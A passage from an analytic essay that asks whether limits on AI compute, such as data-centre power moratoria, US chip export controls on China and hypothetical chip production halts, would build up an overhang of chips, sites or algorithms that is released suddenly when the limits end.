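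Most moratoria stop officials from accepting new applications but leave existing approvals alone, so a project is unaffected if it already has its permits, is outside the boundary or needs no approval until after the pause. In Michigan, SemiAnalysis found 45 moratoria that would affect almost no planned capacity. Its audit left out the Texas permit pause, and SemiAnalysis has customers who invest in data centres and would welcome the result. But *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a law firm analysis in National Law Review, also finds that state law often protects projects with existing approvals.

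On these numbers, the pauses could cause only a small stockpile. If companies bought and stored enough racks for all 2.3 gigawatts, they would hold about 16,000 racks worth about $65 billion. Morgan Stanley's forecast shortfall from ordinary causes, 32 gigawatts, is about 14 times larger, although it covers an extra year. None of the 2026 restrictions is a good test of what buyers do under a freeze.

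### What it costs to keep a chip in storage

A company would hesitate to store chips through a long freeze because it could probably buy the same computing for less at the end. Suppose AWS put the whole $5 billion August delivery into a warehouse, added $3 billion of chips a month for the next 23 months, and switched nothing on until two years had passed. Suppose also that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year as the year before, which is the rate at which Epoch AI finds that chips' energy efficiency improves. AWS would have spent $74 billion on computing that it could then buy new for about $53 billion. Waiting to buy would have saved it about $21 billion, plus about $4 billion in interest at 5 percent.

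The result depends on the assumed fall in prices, which could be slower when chips are scarce. Writing the racks off evenly over six years from delivery would give a smaller loss of about $13 billion. Either way, storing chips makes sense only if the company fears it could not get them later. That fear was reasonable in early 2026, when chips were the bottleneck. A general freeze on power would remove much of the reason for it, since no buyer could use more chips and suppliers would be looking for customers.

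Amazon has made no such retreat. It still plans to spend $220 billion on capital investment in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Singh, even though its free cash flow over the previous 12 months was minus $42.4 billion. Amazon can justify this as long as it expects its racks to earn money within months. If a two-year freeze were announced, lenders and shareholders would ask why it was paying for machines that earn nothing. Morgan Stanley already warns that deployment delays could reduce demand for memory and other components, which would in turn mean fewer orders for the factories.

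Chips remain useful after their price falls, however. A two-year-old rack performs as many operations per second as it did when new. AWS has never retired its servers with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, according to ServerNews' *AWS*, and Google keeps seven- and eight-year-old processors fully in use. As ServerNews points out, both companies have an interest in telling investors that chips last. AWS also cut its A100 prices by a third in 2025, but customers kept renting the chips. Depreciation therefore shrinks an overhang only by discouraging purchases, because the chips a company already owns will still work when power is available again.

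During a short freeze, companies would probably keep buying chips, but six months of purchases add up to only a small overhang. A long freeze leaves time for a large stock to form, but it also gives companies the strongest reason to stop buying. If the end date is uncertain, a company that thinks the freeze could end any month will want some chips ready.

### More computing from the same electricity

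Owners can also put new chips where old ones were. Take a site that can deliver 1 gigawatt to its racks and is forbidden to draw more. It holds about 7,000 GB300 racks, worth $28 billion at $4 million each. If the owner replaces a third of them every year with the newest available, at the same cost per watt, the bill is about $9.4 billion a year. If efficiency goes on rising 1.4 times a year, the site's compute after three years is

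$$\frac{1.4 + 1.4^2 + 1.4^3}{3} \approx 2.0$$

times what it was. An owner who replaced everything every year would reach 2.7 times, at three times the cost.

| Years into the freeze | A third of racks replaced each year | All racks replaced each year | World compute with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 17.6 |

A freeze on power therefore slows the growth of compute without stopping it. Owners could save some more power through better cooling, since GPUs take only about 40 percent of a frontier site's peak power, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Singh cites. However, newer racks need liquid cooling that older halls may lack, and owners lose revenue from a rack while technicians replace it.

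Replacement puts some of the new chips to use, but the old ones join the stock if their owners keep them. The jump after two years can then be bounded for the case where sites and power lines are finished and need only permission. If companies buy only the third they replace each year, they end up owning 2.1 times their original compute and running 1.5 times, so switching everything on gives a jump of about 1.5 times. If they instead buy all the chips that factories would have made without a freeze, they own 6.8 times their original compute and the jump is about 4.7 times. The earlier figure of 3.4 for this case is based on the costlier policy of installing the newest chips everywhere.

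Most of the gap between 1.5 and 4.7 comes from how many chips companies buy during the freeze. The cost of storage makes the lower part of the range more likely if the freeze has a known end two years away. A 1.5-fold jump is smaller than a normal year's growth.

### Moving the chips elsewhere

Racks of chips are easier to move than power stations, so a company blocked in one place can use its chips in another. AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, warns in *Bans and Moratoriums* that developers may respond to a local ban by moving the proposal to a neighbouring district with weaker rules. A project can sometimes avoid a moratorium without moving. According to SemiAnalysis, the moratorium in Brownsville, Texas, does not cover SpaceX's planned data centre because the city removed the land from its limits. Archie Hall of The Economist, quoted by Tom's Hardware,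 guesses that moratoria affect where companies build more than whether they build.

Developers can also avoid the grid. Kern, who writes for the energy site OilPrice, says the Texas projects being built tend to have their own power and a customer, and gives the example of a plant that Chevron is building to supply Microsoft without a grid connection. A rule that covers only grid approvals would not prevent this. The Texas permit pause formally covered gas generators too, but the campaign groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance reported that the regulator mailed preliminary approvals for three gas-fired projects within days of Abbott's order. Abbott's press secretary replied that the regulator had approved no permits.

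A national rule, such as the moratorium proposed in Senate bill S.4214, would stop companies from getting around restrictions by moving chips to another state, but they could still send chips abroad, subject to export controls. Foreign buyers would take older chips as well as new ones. ServerNews reports that Chinese companies want Nvidia's H200 because it outperforms the chips they can buy at home, even as American firms prepare for a newer generation.

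Chips that move to places where they can be powered are used instead of stockpiled, so relocation shrinks the overhang that opponents of a power limit object to. It also shortens the delay that supporters want, because the world's compute keeps growing. The exception is a training run that needs all its chips at one site. Chips spread over distant sites may serve customers well but still be hard to combine into one large run, and a company might bring them back together once the limit ended.

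### How fast power returns

How fast any jump happens depends on which step the restriction blocked, for the same reason that limits early in the supply chain leave little stockpiled to release.

Approval to connect to the grid can bring power back quickly if the site, substation and lines are all finished, but few sites in a queue are that far along. ERCOT's queue in Texas held 474 gigawatts in November, more than five times the highest demand its grid has ever met, and the chair of the state's utility commission has said that much of that load will never come. Projects that still need lines and transformers typically wait about three years in most of the United States, according to Fortune, and the utility that serves northern Virginia has warned of waits of up to seven. A pause can also delay the planning that comes before construction. ERCOT officials said their pause might affect the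 long-term load forecast and the reliability assessment, according to Walton (2026), *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*.

Permitting resumes faster than anything else, at least in Texas. The environmental regulator resumed reviews on 16 November and apparently issued SpaceX an air permit for a $24 billion project within days, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. But a permit only allows a company to start or continue building. SpaceX still has to build its site, which would take another two or three years on Amazon's schedule. A short pause may not delay completion at all if the company was waiting for transformers anyway, which is one reason SemiAnalysis found so few late projects.

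New power generation is the slowest to return after a restriction lifts. According to Epoch AI's lead times, building a large power plant takes at least a year and a half longer than getting chips delivered. A company that has just received permission to build a plant can therefore wait a year or more before ordering chips, so it has little reason to have stockpiled them during the restriction.

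## Do power and sites pile up when chips are restricted?

Power and sites did pile up in China, although mostly not because of the chip restrictions, and no jump followed when the United States loosened them in 2026. US export controls have restricted Chinese companies' purchases of the most advanced AI chips since October 2022, while Chinese utilities and builders kept rapidly adding power and data centres. This is the closest real case to a limit on one input while the others grow.

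The export controls on China differ from a worldwide halt in chip production in two ways. The factories kept running, because Nvidia sold its chips to other customers, and the controls leaked. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with his company's chips into China (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, which suggest that their developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation the United States bars from China. Smuggled chips use power and sites that would otherwise sit idle, so China's overhang is probably smaller than it would be if no chips had been smuggled.

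### Power and data centres since 2022

China's generating capacity grew from about 2,560 gigawatts at the end of 2022 to 3,350 at the end of 2024, according to its National Energy Administration. Most of the new capacity is wind and solar, which run only part of the time, so consumption is a better guide to how much the power supply grew. Annual consumption rose by about 1,200 terawatt-hours over those two years, equivalent to almost 140 gigawatts of continuous power. This increase is more than four times the 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimates for all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

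Factories, homes and vehicles used nearly all of this electricity. China would have built the power stations without any AI industry, so they are hard to count as a stock that piled up because chips were scarce. Still, they make power unlikely to hold back a Chinese rebound. Rui Ma, who follows Chinese technology companies, told Fortune (2025) after a tour of the country that nobody there still debates whether data centres will get enough power, though she said she is not an energy expert.

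Data centres are closer to a real stockpile, since many were meant for AI. In 2022 Beijing launched its "east data, west computing" programme, which steers new data centres towards the solar and wind farms of the west, according to Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*. Developing Telecoms, citing Reuters, reports that the government licensed at least 7,000 data centres between 2022 and mid-2025, and invested 24.7 billion yuan ($3.4 billion) in such projects in 2024, about ten times as much as in 2023. Most of the 7,000 are presumably ordinary data centres. Developers had announced more than 500 data centres designed for AI by 2024 and completed at least 150.

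Estimates of China's computing power depend on what one counts. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, put China's share of the world's computing power at 26 percent, second to the United States. That figure includes ordinary servers. For AI supercomputers alone, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* put China's share at about 15 percent in early 2025 and America's at about 75 percent. Neither figure includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

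### Why so many new data centres stood idle

In March 2025, Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review reported that, according to Chinese news outlets, up to 80 percent of China's newly built computing resources were unused. At first sight, this is what we would expect if the overhang objection were correct.

Many of China's idle data centres had chips but lacked customers. If they had lacked only chips, anyone with chips to rent out could have charged more for them. Instead, the monthly rent for a server with eight Nvidia H100s fell from 180,000 yuan to 75,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, which adds that H100s kept flowing into China despite the controls.

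Chen's sources blamed poor planning and weak demand. According to AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), an account of her report, the new centres mainly rented out chips for training. More than 140 companies had registered to build large models, but only about a tenth were still active at the end of 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an efficient model, which persuaded more small firms to give up training their own. Demand moved towards running models for users, which works best near big cities, but many of the new centres were in remote regions. Some owners had never planned to earn money from computing and wanted subsidies, land or cheap electricity.

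DeepSeek cannot be the whole explanation, because the idleness started earlier. Data Center Knowledge's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* reports that a Chinese publication had complained of idle servers and closed centres by late 2023.

Hardware played some part in the glut. The Star lists mismatched GPUs among the causes, and Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* explains that centres mix Nvidia and Huawei chips, which need different software and are hard to combine in one service. The export controls probably made this worse by pushing buyers towards whatever chips they could get, but nobody has separated that effect from the others. The 80 percent figure is an upper bound from unnamed local outlets. Reuters later reported that use was as low as 20 to 30 percent, which fits, but neither number measures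 how many centres were short of chips.

The remote sites would be more useful if the chip limit ended, because a training run does not need to be near its users. Their usefulness for a single large run would depend on how many chips each could hold, and the centres that local governments built by the hundred are unlikely to be large.

### Buying ahead of each tightening

Chinese companies ordered early whenever a new export control seemed likely. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first controls, and the rest was for chips to be delivered in 2024. The United States extended the controls to the A800 in October 2023. In the first half of 2024, according to Reuters, Chinese buyers accounted for about 30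 percent of Samsung's revenue from high-bandwidth memory, and in December the United States restricted exports of that memory too. The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, the next slowed-down chip, in the first three months of 2025. The United States halted H20 sales in April.

Orders overstate deliveries. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in late April 2025, and said the halt had stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion worth. Even so, a few billion dollars' worth of chips can meet a developer's needs for the first months of a limit.

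Stockpiling chips before a chip limit does little to enlarge a later jump in compute. A company with enough power for the chips can switch them on straight away, so its compute keeps growing for a while under the limit and it has no chips in reserve when the limit ends. Memory is slightly different, because it is useless until it is attached to a processor. Chinese chipmakers can draw on stored memory until it runs out, and then the limit constrains them more.

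### The H200 reopening

The United States has twice allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip that it had previously blocked. The first was the H20, which it allowed in July 2025, three months after halting sales, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, and its finance chief, Colette Kress, blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition for the shortfall in orders.

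The second reopening involved the H200, a faster chip from Nvidia's Hopper generation. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and in January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. Reuters reported at the end of December that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, at around $27,000 each, and that Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock.

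Half a year later, hardly any of the chips had arrived. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The US had licensed more buyers in the meantime (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips reportedly had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

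The American terms, listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), account for some of the delay. Sales to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to customers in the United States, or use production capacity that American buyers needed. A third party had to test the chips in the United States, where they incurred a 25 percent tariff, and buyers in China had to pass screening.

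By the autumn the main obstacle was Beijing, which wants its companies to depend less on American technology. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and that they should favour Chinese processors for running models. In November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* had already warned that Hong Kong could not power the chips itself.

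The stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips to Chinese customers for the quarter ending 25 October. That would pay for about 90,000 chips at $27,000 each, or 600,000 at $4,000 each. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the sales, or the two sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

If the higher figure is right, these chips are an overhang in the strict sense. They are finished, their buyers want them, and the mainland has power for them. At 700 watts each, plus Epoch AI's allowance for servers, networks and cooling, 600,000 H200s would need only about 1 gigawatt. The table shows what different numbers of H200s could do in a two-month run, using the same assumptions as for the OpenAI and New Carlisle runs. Each H200 counts as one H100 because the two chips have about the same processing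 power.

| H200s | Two-month training run (FLOP) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000, as several companies received | 1.6e25 | Slightly less than GPT-4 (2e25) |
| 100,000, one company's full allowance | 1.6e26 | A third of Grok 4 (5e26) |
| 600,000, the reported Hong Kong stock | 9.3e26 | Almost twice Grok 4 |

No company would get all 600,000. If China held 10 to 15 percent of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or two to three million, the Hong Kong stock would raise China's total compute by 20 to 30 percent. The world's total grows by far more than that in an ordinary year.

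Chinese buyers still wanted the chips. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market by the end of October, about three times as much as a year earlier. H100 rents had fallen before 2025, and this reversal suggests that chips had become the binding input in China by late 2026.

On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had again stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, but gave no reason. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechCrunch that China had already largely refused to accept deliveries, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Three days later the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that he expected no change in American policy, as International Business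 Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks* reported. The limit had formally been loose for ten months by then, but few chips had reached China.

This weakens the premise that a limit ends suddenly. A chip sale needs the consent of the seller's government, the buyer's government and the manufacturer, and any of them can replace one limit with another. Lifting a domestic cap would require the consent of fewer parties, so it could end much more abruptly.

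### Why factories set the pace of a rebound

The H200s in Hong Kong came from factories that had never stopped making chips. A worldwide halt in production would leave no such stock, so a rebound could not begin until factories made new chips.

The H20 episode suggests how long chip supply can take to recover after a restriction ends. When Washington halted H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia gave up its booked capacity at TSMC, which reassigned the production lines to other customers. According to The Information, Huang said after sales reopened in July that making new H20s from scratch could take nine months. The three-month halt could therefore have delayed new H20s by about a year, though Nvidia still had finished ones to sell.

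Part of that delay is physical, because an advanced wafer spends three months or more in the factory before packaging begins, and spending more money doesn't shorten the process much. The rest comes from queues. In November 2026 Kress said that the new export rules would not affect Nvidia's overall revenue, because customers were already waiting for its newer Vera Rubin chips. A Chinese buyer who returns to the market would therefore compete with customers who have booked the output in advance. Chinese companies wanted two million H200s in 2026, almost three times Nvidia's stock, and the American licence terms forbade Nvidia to make the rest at the expense of American customers.

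During a long worldwide halt, the condition of chip factories would depend on what the rule banned. TSMC can make phone and laptop processors on the same lines as AI chips, and memory makers can switch from high-bandwidth memory to ordinary memory. If the rule banned only AI chips, the lines would stay busy, the engineers would keep their jobs, and AI chip output could return within about a year. If it also shut the lines down, staff would leave, toolmakers would lose orders, and factories that reopened would have to relearn how to make advanced chips with few defects. Even a mild slump in orders seems to have effects two years later, since cautious investment in 2023 and 2024 contributed to the shortage of 2026.

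Designs, however, would pile up. Nvidia's engineers could keep improving chips while no factory was making them, so each wafer would yield more compute when production resumed. If compute per wafer improved 1.4 times a year, as energy efficiency does, factories that returned to their old wafer output after two years would add about 1.2 times the old stock in the first year. That would multiply the stock by 2.2, instead of 1.6 with the old designs. If restarting took nine months, the factories would produce only about three months of output that year, and the multiple would be about 1.3. Even 2.2 is below the 2.6 of an ordinary year, and it is probably too high, because nobody would have tested the new designs in production and first attempts at a new chip often need corrections.

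### Would anyone build for chips that may not come?

An empty data centre is cheaper to hold than a warehouse of chips. Builders usually budget about $12 million per megawatt for a data centre without its chips, or about $12 billion for a 1-gigawatt site. Two years of interest at 5 percent would add about $1.2 billion. The buildings and transformers would lose little value in that time, while stored chips might lose half of theirs. On cost alone, sites would accumulate more readily during a chip halt than chips would during a power freeze.

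The need for financing limits this buildup. Developers usually borrow against a tenant's contract, and few tenants will sign for a building they cannot fill with chips. China's builders carried on under the chip controls because local governments and state-owned firms supplied much of the money, and many investors cared more about subsidies than about tenants. They slowed once it was obvious that data centres were idle. According to BTW Media's *China reins in data centre boom with national cloud platform*, the state planner set minimum levels of use for data centres and banned small local projects, and developers cancelled more than 100 projects in 18 months. This suggests that a subsidised boom can outlast demand by a year or two, and private builders would presumably stop sooner.

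Southeast Asia may soon provide a cleaner test. Chinese companies had rented so much computing there that their demand set off a building boom, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, or to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than roughly 750 H100s' worth of computing. By 26 November Nvidia had put orders from operators in the four Asian countries on hold, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026), and Malaysia could suffer most. Sites there now have power but no certainty of chips. It is too early to know whether their owners will finish the buildings, find other tenants or abandon the projects. American-owned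 operators appear to be exempt, so some owners could sell their sites to them.

Owners of idle sites have other ways to earn money. In China some sold the electricity meant for AI back to the grid at a profit. A new centre in Zhengzhou reportedly gave local technology firms free computing vouchers, and Sixth Tone suggests that owners could refit idle centres for cloud services and other industries. According to Malay Mail (2025), Beijing planned a national cloud service to sell surplus computing capacity, with the three state telecoms companies connecting the centres. Distance and incompatible hardware make that difficult. In *"Experts" wrong again*, kdwalmsley (2026), an enthusiast for Chinese industrial policy, claims that foreign AI companies have since rented much of the surplus.

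AI companies can displace some of these uses more easily than others. American bitcoin miners have already leased powered sites to AI companies, because leasing earns them more than mining does from the same electricity. Miners' sites are therefore still part of the overhang, but power that a utility has promised to homes or a steelworks is not, since the utility can't drop those customers for a better one.

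The most important use for the power and sites may be running substitute chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that the export rules allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Beijing also wants Chinese processors to run most models. Weaker chips generally do less work per watt, so a country with plentiful power can partly make up for them by running more. The sites then fill up, while labs can get more from the weaker chips by improving their algorithms. Some overhang remains, because owners could replace the weak chips with better ones when the limit ended, though only as fast as factories made them.

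## Do algorithms keep improving when hardware is held back?

Algorithms keep improving when hardware is held back, though probably more slowly than before. A government can stop the building of power plants, data centres and chips, but once researchers have found a better training method, a developer can use it by changing the software on machines it already owns, without waiting for equipment or permits. Limits on hardware affect methods only indirectly, by leaving researchers with fewer machines for experiments, and the evidence on how much this matters is divided.

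### How fast methods improve

Researchers express algorithmic progress as a yearly factor. At 3x a year, a capability that took 9e25 FLOP of training to reach would take 3e25 a year later and 1e25 the year after that. The factor includes gains from better training data as well as better code.

The 3x estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that compute needs fall faster, by about 6x a year. It places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, then uses three generations of Meta's Llama models to work out how much capability a developer gains from compute alone. The 6x figure comes from the improvement in frontier models that their extra compute could not explain. But the three Llama generations separately give 5x, 4x and 20x, and the full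 range runs from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

The highest estimates are in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI. MIRI estimates that once one lab reaches a level of capability, the compute other labs need to match it falls 16x to 60x a year. ("Catch-up" here means matching another lab, not returning to trend after a limit ends.) The results for single capability levels range from 2x to 30,000x. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 6x estimate, objected that a method with such a spread is unreliable and that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks. He agreed, however, that 3x is too low for labs that are catching up.

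In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter that reviews these studies, Epoch AI estimates 10x a year, with little confidence. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, a much lower rate of about 2.5x a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
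|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | Matching GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5x | Not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Main training stage, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x, as later updated |
| Ho and colleagues | Models at the frontier | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | Followers, best guess | 20x | 2x to 200x |

Under a limit on hardware, the rate of algorithmic progress at the frontier matters most, because it determines how far the leading labs get on the machines they have. The followers' rate determines how soon a threshold set in FLOP stops excluding dangerous models. Followers also gain by training small models on the output of larger ones. Those gains would gradually shrink under a freeze, since nobody could train the next, larger model to copy from.

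### One method improves every machine

In *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, better software raises the value of all existing compute, while better hardware helps only the compute that companies buy afterward. If a developer with 1,000 racks finds a way to train with half the compute, it has, in effect, 2,000 racks the next day.

Better algorithms can be used on existing chips, while better chip designs require new ones. This difference is usually modest because most computing power comes from recent chips. When compute grows 2.6 times a year, about 60 percent of it is less than a year old, so a better chip soon makes up most of the total. If chip production halts, a better design doesn't help until the factories reopen, though a better algorithm is still as useful as before.

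Effective compute combines the two kinds of progress:

$$W = h \times s^{T}$$

Here h is the factor by which hardware has grown, s is the yearly improvement in methods, and T is the number of years. If hardware does not grow for two years, h is 1 and W reaches 9 when methods improve 3x a year, or 36 at 6x. If the limit was a cap on run size and 6.8 times as much hardware is available when it ends, W can reach about 61 or 245 instead.

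| Effective size of the largest run (start = 1) | Methods improve 3x a year | Methods improve 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of a two-year freeze | 9 | 36 |
| Right after a 6.8-fold hardware release | 61 | 245 |
| One year after a two-year halt in chip production | 43 | 346 |
| *No limit, after two years* | 61 | 245 |
| *No limit, after three years* | 475 | 3,800 |

If algorithms improve 3x a year, a two-year hardware freeze allows about as much progress as 13 months of ordinary growth. At 6x a year, it allows about 16 months' worth. Freezing hardware alone therefore slows frontier progress by roughly a third to a half.

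The sudden step is 6.8-fold in both columns, regardless of how fast methods improve, because labs apply each new method as soon as they have it. The step starts from a higher level, though, because the models just before it are already, in effect, 9 or 36 times better trained than those at the start of the limit.

The table assumes that algorithms keep improving at past rates while hardware stays fixed. But researchers measured those rates in years when labs' compute and staff were both growing fast.

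### What past innovations needed

Barnett (2025), also at MIRI, estimated how much hardware past research had used in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including methods inherited from earlier models in each family. He chose these models because their developers had described the training in detail. For each method, he added up the FLOP of every model trained for the experiments in the paper that introduced it, and estimated the speed of the hardware. He did not have usable figures for every paper.

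He then imagined two kinds of rule, one limiting the number of operations a research group may use and the other limiting the speed of the hardware it may own. About half of the methods would have been possible with operations capped at the amount that trained GPT-2, and about half with hardware capped at the speed of eight H100s, which is a single server. A quarter of the methods needed almost no operations because they reorganise the same arithmetic to run faster, but testing them can take many chips at once.

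These caps are far stricter than anything in this debate. A worldwide freeze at 2026 levels would leave the leading developers with hundreds of thousands of chips each. But research needs are growing. Among methods that required real computation, the FLOP used to develop a new one grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. Barnett calculates that if these trends continue, the typical method in 2028 will need 1e24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which has 700,000 H100 equivalents, could run about 700 such experiments at once, each taking a little over a month. So even under a freeze, the typical experiment would stay within a big lab's reach for several years, although a university would struggle.

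Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. His figures cover only the experiments in published papers, so they omit failed attempts, most of the later work that tested methods at full scale, and everything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google kept secret. They also exclude post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions, which has become a major source of progress. However, researchers under a cap would presumably run smaller experiments and stop bad ones earlier, so in that respect he overcounts the methods a cap would have blocked. The omitted experiments seem the larger problem, because a lab may try dozens of ideas for each one it publishes.

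### Methods that pay only at scale

Some methods help small models little but large ones a great deal. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes how his team at the University of Chicago added well-known improvements to a small version of GPT-2. The improvements that work at any size together cut compute by a factor of about 3.5. From the research literature, the team estimated that methods that depend on scale cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more. The most important of these is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Josephson attributes perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain to such methods, and expects hardware controls to slow progress without stopping it.

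The most detailed evidence comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small transformers alongside LSTMs, the older networks that transformers replaced, and removed later refinements one group at a time. Most refinements gave small compute savings that did not change with model size. The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew with model size, from about 8 times at one level of accuracy to 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating to the largest runs of 2023, they attribute 88 percent of the gains they can account for, on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and to a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The older *Algorithmic progress in language models* credited the transformer with only about 20 percent because it treated the compute saving as a fixed factor of seven.

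Gundlach and colleagues infer that energy shortages, chip shortages or regulation could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because researchers would find it harder to discover better algorithms and to benefit from them. Their evidence is thin for such a large claim. The experiments used at most about 1e18 FLOP, and Epoch AI calls extrapolating across five orders of magnitude heroic. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that rise more easily than scale does.

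An algorithm can be discovered with little compute even if most of its benefit comes at larger scale. By Barnett's count, the 2017 experiments that introduced the transformer took about 4e19 FLOP on one machine with eight GPUs, hardware that a university department could afford. Most of the gain came later, as other labs trained larger models. However, Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small tests and fail in large ones, and a lab needs large tests to identify them.

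Scale-dependent methods matter for the overhang because they are the one kind of software progress that can accumulate under a hardware limit. A lab could discover such a method during a freeze, gain little from it at first, and gain much more once larger runs became possible. In Epoch AI's reading of the same experiments, the transformer's advantage rose from 6.3 times at 1e15 FLOP to 26 times at 3e16. If a new method scaled as steeply against its predecessor, it would at least double the effect of a 6.8-fold release, for a total jump of about 15 times or more. That is close to a worst case, since a change on the scale of the transformer has come about once in a decade.

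### Does a shortage of compute hold back researchers?

Economists treat this as a question of substitution. A lab short of compute can hire more people if researchers can replace experiments with more careful thought, but extra people achieve little if every idea needs a large test.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how readily AI labs can substitute compute for research labor. They used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when the price of compute fell steeply relative to wages, and examined how far the labs shifted towards compute in response. An elasticity of substitution above 1 means one input can readily replace the other, and an elasticity near 0 means more of one is useless without more of the other. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw compute, but about zero when they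 counted how many experiments of near-frontier size a lab could afford.

The two results point in opposite directions, and the data are too weak to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, and for lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. They based that ratio on one press report about OpenAI in 2024.

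Even the pessimistic result does not imply that a hardware freeze would stop research. The number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run is its research compute divided by the size of its largest run. A freeze holds both constant, so the lab could run as many of these experiments as before. Progress would still slow under steady effort, because most evidence suggests that each improvement is harder to find than the last. It would slow more if labs moved machines from experiments to training, as they probably would.

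Under a cap on the size of training runs, by contrast, labs could use some of their growing stock of chips to do many more small experiments, though they could not test anything above the cap. Methods that work at any size might then improve faster than they would without the cap.

### Efficiency in chip-limited labs

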